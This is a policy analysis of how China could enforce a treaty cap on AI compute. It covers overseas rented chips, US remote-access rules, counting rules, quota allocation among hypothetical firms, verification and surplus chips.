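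The American threshold is low for a commercial rule but high for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. At the efficiency they assume, 750 H100s would reach the treaty's training ceiling in about 16 days, so a Chinese startup could stay under the threshold and still exceed the ceiling within a month.

The bureau also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for social media users. This helps ByteDance, whose apps depend on such software. But the same chip can move in and out of the rule as its use changes, so companies that rent out chips would have to know what their customers are running.

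Under the rule, a foreign data centre that starts selling enough computing to a Chinese customer must get a licence, even if it bought its hardware years ago for another purpose, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Suppliers must also keep records of whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners.

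Washington has also restricted exports of advanced chips to countries where companies build data centres and rent out the computing power. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American. The published version of the rule adds the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule may not hold up in court. The bureau used to tell companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had pressed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to restrict remote access. The bill passed the House in January but had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia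 flags legal risks for chip buyers*. If a court agreed with the bureau's old position, Chinese customers could rent the chips again.

Nvidia has its own limit and will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, Mint reports, citing CNBC. A company with 100,000 chips could still rent 50,000 of them to Chinese companies, so the policy mainly affects data centres built for Chinese tenants. Better evidence of where chips are may come soon from Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that lawmakers have agreed to add bills to the annual defence package, and that these bills would require exported chips to carry a tag showing which country they are in.

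### What Beijing can reach through the parent

Beijing has no authority over a Malaysian company that rents out AI chips, but the customer's parent company has its offices, staff and most of its revenue in China. Beijing's most direct option would be to order the parent to report and limit the computing power that its whole group uses. The CAC's fine on Didi's Cayman Islands parent is a useful precedent, though for a foreign cluster officials would work in the other direction, from a parent run from Beijing or Hangzhou to its subsidiary in Singapore.

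Beijing's approval requirements for outbound investment would cover some new data centres abroad. Under the NDRC's 2018 rules, Chinese companies need approval for overseas projects in "sensitive" countries or industries and must register most others. The NDRC's list of sensitive industries includes hotels and cinemas but not data centres, though it could add them. Until it did, a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary using its own money for a non-sensitive project would have to report it only if it cost $300 million or more, enough to buy about 10,000 chips at Epoch AI's minimum price estimate of $30,000 each.

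An ordinary rental contract is not an investment, so these rules don't cover the main way Chinese companies get computing power abroad. Payments from the mainland still leave a record, because companies must file with the tax authorities before sending more than $50,000 abroad for services. If a subsidiary paid from foreign income, such as TikTok's advertising revenue, the payment need not pass through a Chinese bank.

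Data-export rules could restrict some uses of these chips. A company needs the CAC's approval to send abroad, including to Hong Kong, "important data" or personal information on more than a million people in a year. That could stop a platform from training a model in Malaysia on its mainland users' conversations. It would not stop a startup from training there on public web pages, which it could download without sending anything from China. Beijing could extend the rules to training code or use its controls on technology exports, but inspectors could easily miss the small files that engineers send when working remotely.

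Officials can also pressure people. China's exit law lets the government stop citizens from leaving the country if it decides their departure could harm national security or interests. Founders who live in Beijing and hope for permission to list their companies will probably cancel a foreign contract when a regulator asks. The threat is weaker against staff who already live in Singapore.

Cancelling the rentals could be expensive. If the hypothetical platform's 30,000 chips cost as much as Amazon charges for reserved H200s, the rent would be about $1.4 billion a year. A landlord with a three-year contract could sue for the remaining rent, and a court in Singapore or London would not necessarily accept a Chinese order as an excuse when the contract was to be carried out in Malaysia. The platform might have to pay for chips it could not use. Beijing also could not seal the machines, so the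 landlord could rent them to someone else, and China's total would fall by 30,000 without reducing the world's total.

### Whether a domestic cap would push training abroad

The best evidence is the American ban on sales to China, which suggests that companies move their computing when a rule covers only one side of a border. A Chinese cap would give them a similar reason to move. If the invented platform had to switch off 10,000 of its mainland chips, it could replace them in Malaysia for about $456 million a year at Amazon's price. ByteDance's January budget for 2026 was about fifty times that. The platform might even be better off, since foreign providers could rent it newer Blackwell chips, which American law bars from the mainland. An eight-chip Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market in October, CNA reports.

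Two things would slow the move abroad. Foreign data centres need spare power, which can run out quickly, as Hong Kong shows. The American rule now also restricts Chinese tenants' access to most of the hardware they would want. If Washington refused most licences, Chinese companies could rent far fewer chips abroad to get around the cap. The two policies could support each other in this way, even though the American rule is meant to weaken Chinese AI companies and Beijing has protested against it.

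Huawei's chips would be harder to contain. A company that had to retire Ascend accelerators could ship them to a friendly country, install them in its own building there and run them remotely from China. Washington could threaten the host country with sanctions, but it could not block the shipment by refusing a licence. Beijing would be in the best position to stop this, by requiring a permit to export any registered accelerator and having customs officers enforce the rule. Before granting a permit, it would need to check that the destination country would count the chips.

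### Who should count the chips

The host country has the practical advantages because it can inspect the building, read the electricity meter and arrest anyone who breaks a seal. In a step towards such oversight, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also makes each government responsible for the clusters on its own territory.

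Counting chips against the cap of the country that hosts them works only if the host countries join the treaty. If Malaysia stayed out, a data center operator there could take every chip that Chinese companies gave up. Malaysia has few AI companies of its own, so even if it joined, it might bargain for a large allowance and rent it to Chinese and American companies. A Chinese platform would then be training on Malaysia's allowance while China stayed within its cap.

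Counting chips by user would close that route. Washington would find it hard to call this unreasonable, because its own rule attributes rented computing to the country where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. But Washington would have to accept that chips in American cloud companies' many foreign data centres count towards an American ceiling when American companies use them. Counting by user could also count some chips twice. If Malaysia reported the hypothetical platform's 30,000 rented chips by location and China reported them by user, the two registers together would list 120,000 chips when only 90,000 existed.

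The best compromise is probably to list each machine on a single register, kept by the host country, that also names the company controlling its use. The host would count a chip towards its own cap if it had joined the treaty and admitted inspectors; otherwise China would count it. The platform's Malaysian chips would then leave China's total when Malaysia joined, which would at least give Beijing a reason to press its neighbours to sign. Beijing could separately limit each company's total use across all countries, so that the platform gained nothing by renting in a member state.

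A limit by user would still require Beijing to decide which companies are Chinese. Alibaba could not realistically leave, because its customers, warehouses and most of its staff are in China. A startup of a few hundred people could move its founders and parent company to Singapore, rent everything it needs and become Singaporean on paper within a year. To keep such a company in its count, Beijing would have to stop the founders from leaving or persuade Singapore to count the chips the company uses.

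## Dividing a cap among platforms and startups

Once officials have settled which chips count towards China's total, they have to decide which companies give up chips. Suppose China accepts a cap of 600,000 H100-equivalents while four companies hold a million between them. A video platform has 500,000, a cloud company 300,000, a messaging company 150,000 and a startup 50,000. The four loosely resemble ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, but the sizes are invented because no public source gives the real ones.

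### Cutting chips

The simplest rule cuts every company's use by 40 percent. This approach is called grandfathering in emissions markets, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the formula for a company's allowance as its past use multiplied by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.6, the quotas are 300,000, 180,000, 90,000 and 30,000. Each company keeps its share of the national total, so officials don't have to judge which companies deserve more.

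Equal percentage cuts would hurt some companies much more than others. A platform that had been running its chips half the time could do all its old work on the chips it kept, while a startup that trained around the clock would lose the full 40 percent of its computing. Large training runs would also be delayed longer at companies with fewer chips. Bornstein and Bedi expect the largest runs to reach about 10²⁷ FLOP soon. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume for their draft treaty, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each company used every chip it had, such a run would take the video platform 23 days before the cut and 39 days after it, and the startup 231 days before and 386 after. Neither company could really spare all its chips, but the startup might miss a whole generation of models.

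Chinese startups already complain of delays like this. Moonshot has warned that losing rented computing abroad could lengthen its major release cycles from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and another startup, Z.ai, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model.

Officials could exempt the startup and let the other three share the remaining 550,000. Each would keep about 57.9 percent of its chips, for quotas of roughly 289,500, 173,700 and 86,800. Compared with an equal cut, the video platform would lose about 10,500 more H100-equivalents, the cloud company 6,300 and the messaging company 3,200. Those losses are small for keeping a competitor alive, but a fixed threshold encourages evasion. If the threshold were 50,000, a company with 60,000 would fall to about 34,700 and do better to sell 10,000 just before the count. The video platform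 could split itself into ten subsidiaries with 50,000 each and lose nothing, unless officials counted the whole group together.

A better version exempts each company's first 50,000 chips. That uses up 200,000 of the cap and leaves 400,000 for the other 800,000 chips, so each company keeps half of its chips above 50,000. No company gains by reducing its holdings to get below a threshold, though officials would still have to count chips by corporate group.

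Beijing could also give every company the same quota, as it seems to have done with its first H200s, when ByteDance and Tencent each got about 10,000. In this example, each company would get 150,000 chips. The video platform would lose 70 percent of its chips, the messaging company would lose none, and the startup could buy 100,000 more. Bornstein and Bedi reject uniform quotas because they would make the leading companies turn users away. This objection is strong for chips already in service but weaker for new purchases, because no customer depends on them yet.

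| Rule | Video platform | Cloud company | Messaging company | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the cap | 500,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Equal percentage cut | 300,000 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Startup exempt | 289,500 | 173,700 | 86,800 | 50,000 |
| First 50,000 exempt for everyone | 275,000 | 175,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Equal quotas | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

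### Cutting hours

Beijing could instead leave all one million chips in place and limit each owner to 60 percent of its chips' computing time. The startup's 50,000 chips could then do as much work in a year as 30,000 running constantly, the same as under the equal percentage cut. Nobody would have to move a server, and there would be no surplus chips to store or buy.

Companies with uneven demand would gain most. Suppose the video platform needs 400,000 chips for six hours every evening and 200,000 for the rest of the day. Its average is 250,000, well within an allowance worth 300,000. If it instead had to give up 200,000 chips, it could serve only three quarters of its evening demand.

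The effect on training depends on the accounting period. With an annual allowance, the platform could run all its chips for 219 days and stop in August, so its 23-day training run would still take 23 days. With a daily allowance of 14.4 hours, the same run would take 39 days, as if the company had given up the chips. A foreign government worried about training would want a daily allowance. It would also want to stop companies from saving unused hours, a practice Bornstein and Bedi's scheme allows. If the platform used only half its allowance one year and saved the rest, it could run the equivalent of 450,000 chips the next.

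Checking hours is much harder than checking whether a machine has power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors test parts of it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Under the 60 percent rule, the video platform would have about 1.75 billion idle chip-hours a year. Secretly using 5 percent of them would be equivalent to running 10,000 chips for a year, or about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which is some 300 times the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

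Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with a company's code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange. They also doubt that inspectors could work out what a chip was doing from its power consumption if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive them. Tamper-proof devices attached to each chip might do better, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing one version would take up to two years.

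A time limit is also the easiest limit to break. Operators would only have to change their scheduling software settings, and all one million chips could be running full time within hours, providing two-thirds more computing than the cap allowed.

### Selling and trading quotas

All these rules give quotas away for free. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which governments auction permits for computing power, let the holders trade them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The permits would be harder to evade than a later tax because companies must buy them before they build. That advantage would apply to new chips but not to a million already installed.

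An auction could also price out the startup. If a permit cost only a tenth of Amazon's rental price for a reserved H200, 30,000 permits would cost about $137 million a year. Bornstein and Bedi expect such charges to drive AI companies abroad, which they call AI leakage, so they would give allowances away, as China does in its carbon market.

However, they would not base allowances on past use, because they prefer benchmarking, in which a company's allowance is its output multiplied by an efficiency standard and an adjustment factor. For AI, the output would be the number of operations a company performs, and the standard would be an amount of electricity per operation. This rewards companies that get more computing from the same electricity. Benchmarking would fit a national cap badly because the total allowance rises with output, so officials would have to scale down everyone's quota afterwards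 to reach 600,000. It would probably also penalise companies that had followed official advice to buy Chinese accelerators, which generally use more electricity per operation than Nvidia's. Officials could correct for that with the adjustment factor, but they would then be deciding which companies to favour.

Trading quota might matter more than how officials first divide the cap. Bornstein and Bedi model a company whose product improves with more computing, though each extra operation helps less than the one before. In the simplest version of their model, a company that pays *a* to run each operation uses 1/√*a* operations. If it can also buy and sell quota at a price of *b* per operation, it uses 1/√(*a* + *b*). Its own quota does not appear in the formula, so a company with a generous quota would sell some, a company with a small one would buy, and each would do the same amount of computing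 however officials divided the cap. To bring use down to 60 percent of what it would be without a quota price, *b* would have to be about 1.8 times *a*.

The result depends on a market where anyone can buy at the going price. Here the video platform would hold about half of all quota, and it might leave some unused rather than sell to a startup that was trying to take its users. An anonymous exchange run by the state would make such a refusal harder, though the platform could still keep its quota off the market. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling spare allowances, but the startup in the invented case is short of computing and would need cash to buy them. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme also covers only inference, because they think a cap on training would harm research, while advocates of a treaty worry mainly about training.

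### Handling 400,000 surplus chips

Every rule that cuts chips leaves 400,000 H100-equivalents without a quota, or more under equal quotas if the startup doesn't fill its allowance. Officials must first decide whether idle chips count toward the cap. They would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, as would broken chips. Switching off the excess chips would satisfy a promise to run only 600,000, but not a promise to hold only 600,000. China would presumably prefer to limit the number it runs, since the idle chips would remain available if the treaty collapsed.

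Sealing the chips on site would be the quickest and cheapest method. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts on nuclear material. Inspectors can see from such a seal that someone has opened a container, but the seal does not prevent it. Under the equal cut, the video platform would have about 25,000 eight-chip servers to seal. Electricity meters would help, because 400,000 installed H100s draw nearly 590 megawatts, so a sudden restart would be obvious. But the owner could have the chips running again within hours, probably before foreign governments had agreed on a response.

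Moving the chips to a supervised store would take longer to reverse. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible agreement that would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites, elimination sites or, for a limited time, in transit. If a storage site had no large power supply, a government that wanted to use the chips would have to ship them out and install them again. If it did so at the pace CoreWeave managed in 2025, other countries might have a month or more of warning. The owners would worry about damage on the way and who would pay for it. Foreign governments would worry that the army could get 400,000 accelerators more easily from a state warehouse than from a video company.

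Buying the surplus would settle the owners' claims. It would cost about 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) at the October 2026 price of an H200 server, or about 100 billion at the price a year earlier. The state could then destroy the chips, which would make the cut hardest to undo. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships each country had to scrap, and a chip treaty could list serial numbers in the same way. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. China would presumably keep its factories and could replace 400,000 H100-equivalents much sooner, though sources quoted in The Straits Times say domestic production already can't keep up with demand.

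Companies could also sell or lease chips to one another, and may already have done so. In April 2025 the Chinese business outlet Caijing reported that Tencent had bought about 2 billion yuan of processors, mostly H20s, from ByteDance's stockpile in the first quarter, and that Alibaba had also bought some (Chen, *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*). ByteDance called the report untrue. At about $12,000 each, Tencent's purchase would have been roughly 23,000 H20s, or 3,400 H100-equivalents. Outsiders probably can't find out who is right, because a sale between two mainland companies crosses no border and needs no import approval. A cap would need a way to track these sales, such as requiring notice before every transfer, as the draft treaty does.

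A domestic sale moves chips between companies without reducing the national total. After an equal percentage cut, no company has room under its quota for more chips, so the video platform could sell its surplus in China only to a buyer that also acquired quota. Under equal quotas, the startup could take 100,000 of the chips that the larger companies had to give up. If the platform leased chips to the startup, it would keep ownership, and officials would have to count the chips against the startup's quota. If they counted them against the owner's quota instead, the platform could quickly fill its quota with chips it never used and keep control of who got them.

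### What each company would ask for

ByteDance would want a limit on hours, averaged over as long a period as possible, and a recent date for counting the chips companies already hold. It bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*, so a count at the end of that year would suit it better than one at the start. It would also point to its billion-plus users and ask officials to exempt recommendation software, as Washington has done in its rule on remote access. It could hardly claim to speak for smaller companies, since Caijing reported that it offers less than 10 percent of its computing power for sale.

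The cloud company would say that many of its chips serve its customers. Suppose it rents out half of its 300,000 chips and the equal cut leaves it with 180,000. If it protected the 150,000 it uses itself, its customers would get 30,000, a cut of 80 percent. It would ask for a bigger quota on their behalf, and officials would have to make sure that customers received it. They could require the company to cut its own use by at least the same percentage as its customers'. The company would also resist any ban on growth. Alibaba's long-term target is 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, The Straits Times reports, though the company's chief executive said in November that it might lower the target. That much capacity could power more than 13 million H100s, over twenty times the hypothetical cap.

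Tencent would keep 10,000 more H100-equivalents if the cap exempted every company's first 50,000 chips than if it cut all companies by the same percentage. It might also ask for Chinese accelerators to count for less toward the cap. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, and may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, so it would benefit directly from such a discount.

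The startup would ask for an exemption, or for the right to run all its chips at once during a training run. A startup that owns no chips would need a different rule, because a quota based on past ownership would give it zero. It would depend on the quota of its cloud provider, which might be developing a competing model. Officials could reserve part of the cap for companies that rent chips and let them use their share with any cloud provider.

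All the platforms would ask for leniency towards inference, the running of finished models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent want their RTX Pro 5500s mainly for this, and total Chinese orders for the card exceed 6 million, twice what one of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027, according to The Indian Express. Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to allow inference without allowing much training. Chips in groups of, say, 128 would keep fast connections to each other, but each group would have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Beijing could offer this arrangement for part of the surplus if the treaty counted restricted chips separately. Inspectors would have to check that nobody added a faster cable, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the restriction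 useless.

### Favouring national champions

Dividing the cap by formula would leave some officials unhappy, because Beijing has its own industrial goals. The H200 plan reported in July already concentrated purchases among the AI companies Beijing considered most important. If officials decided that the startup was a national champion and gave it 100,000, the others would share 500,000, and their quotas would fall to about 263,200, 157,900 and 78,900. The startup would double its computing power while its competitors lost almost half of theirs.

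Favouring one startup as a national champion might be a good bet if it used chips better than anyone else. But officials would be judging it by its reputation, and every later dispute over quotas would become an argument about who had the leadership's favour. Companies would spend money on announcing models early or bringing in government investors, and local governments with stakes in startups would take sides. Other countries might also suspect that the champion was doing military work.

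A discount for domestic chips would do more damage, because it could push the national total over the cap even if every company obeyed its quota. Suppose an Ascend chip counted for half its real computing power, and companies filled half of the 600,000 with them. Those 300,000 units of quota would hold 600,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the national total to 900,000. If Beijing wants to help Huawei, it would be safer to give buyers of Chinese chips cheaper loans or electricity and count the chips at their real computing power.

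### A plausible order of measures

Beijing would do best to stop new purchases first, because it can do that before it knows who holds which chips. The NDRC could stop approving imports, and regulators could tell companies to cancel their orders, as the CAC did with the RTX Pro 6000D. Purchases of domestic chips would be harder to stop. The halt would most likely fail at Huawei, T-Head and SMIC, which would need separate orders to stop making and selling accelerators after years of official encouragement to produce more.

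Officials would then compile the register. They could summon the large owners, demand signed declarations of the chips they held on a past date, and compare these with the makers' sales records. In the hypothetical case, three companies hold 95 percent of the chips, so this would cover most of the total in a few weeks. The register would be most likely to miss smuggled hardware at small cloud companies, even with an amnesty.

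While legislators worked on a permanent law, the State Council could limit computing time at the largest sites through permits. This would reduce use quickly without moving any hardware, and owners would accept it more easily than losing machines. But inspectors would have to rely on company logs and electricity meters, so other governments would probably treat the limit only as a sign of good faith. The limit should also have a published end date, or the platforms will lobby to keep it as a substitute for a real cut.

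The Standing Committee would then need to pass a statute that set the quota formula, the treatment of surplus chips, the payments to owners and the inspectors' powers. Its power to do so is clear enough, but drafting would be difficult because ministries, platforms and local governments would ask for special factors in the formula. Exempting each owner's first 50,000 chips and cutting the rest by a single percentage would leave them the least to argue about.

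Officials would start taking chips out of service only after that, beginning with the largest owners. Beijing has some experience of this. In autumn 2025 regulators ordered state-funded data centres that were less than 30 percent complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, two people told Reuters, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). According to The Standard, The Information reported that November that regulators had also barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Both orders apparently concerned new sites, where few customers would have noticed, and neither reportedly required anyone to leave chips idle. Emptying part of a working data centre would be far more disruptive. Officials could seal the surplus chips first and move them to storage over the following months. The most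 likely failure is that they never move the chips, because sealed chips cost the state nothing and would still be available if it changed its mind.

Trading should open last, once the register can reliably track transfers of chips and quotas. A chip regulator could then copy SAMR's supervision of Alibaba, with unannounced inspections between the annual reports. By the fourth year, companies would know where inspectors looked, and the leadership might have other priorities. A small breach at that point, such as a platform restarting a few thousand sealed chips for a busy holiday, would test the cap more than the first cuts did, because punishing it would bring officials little credit at home.
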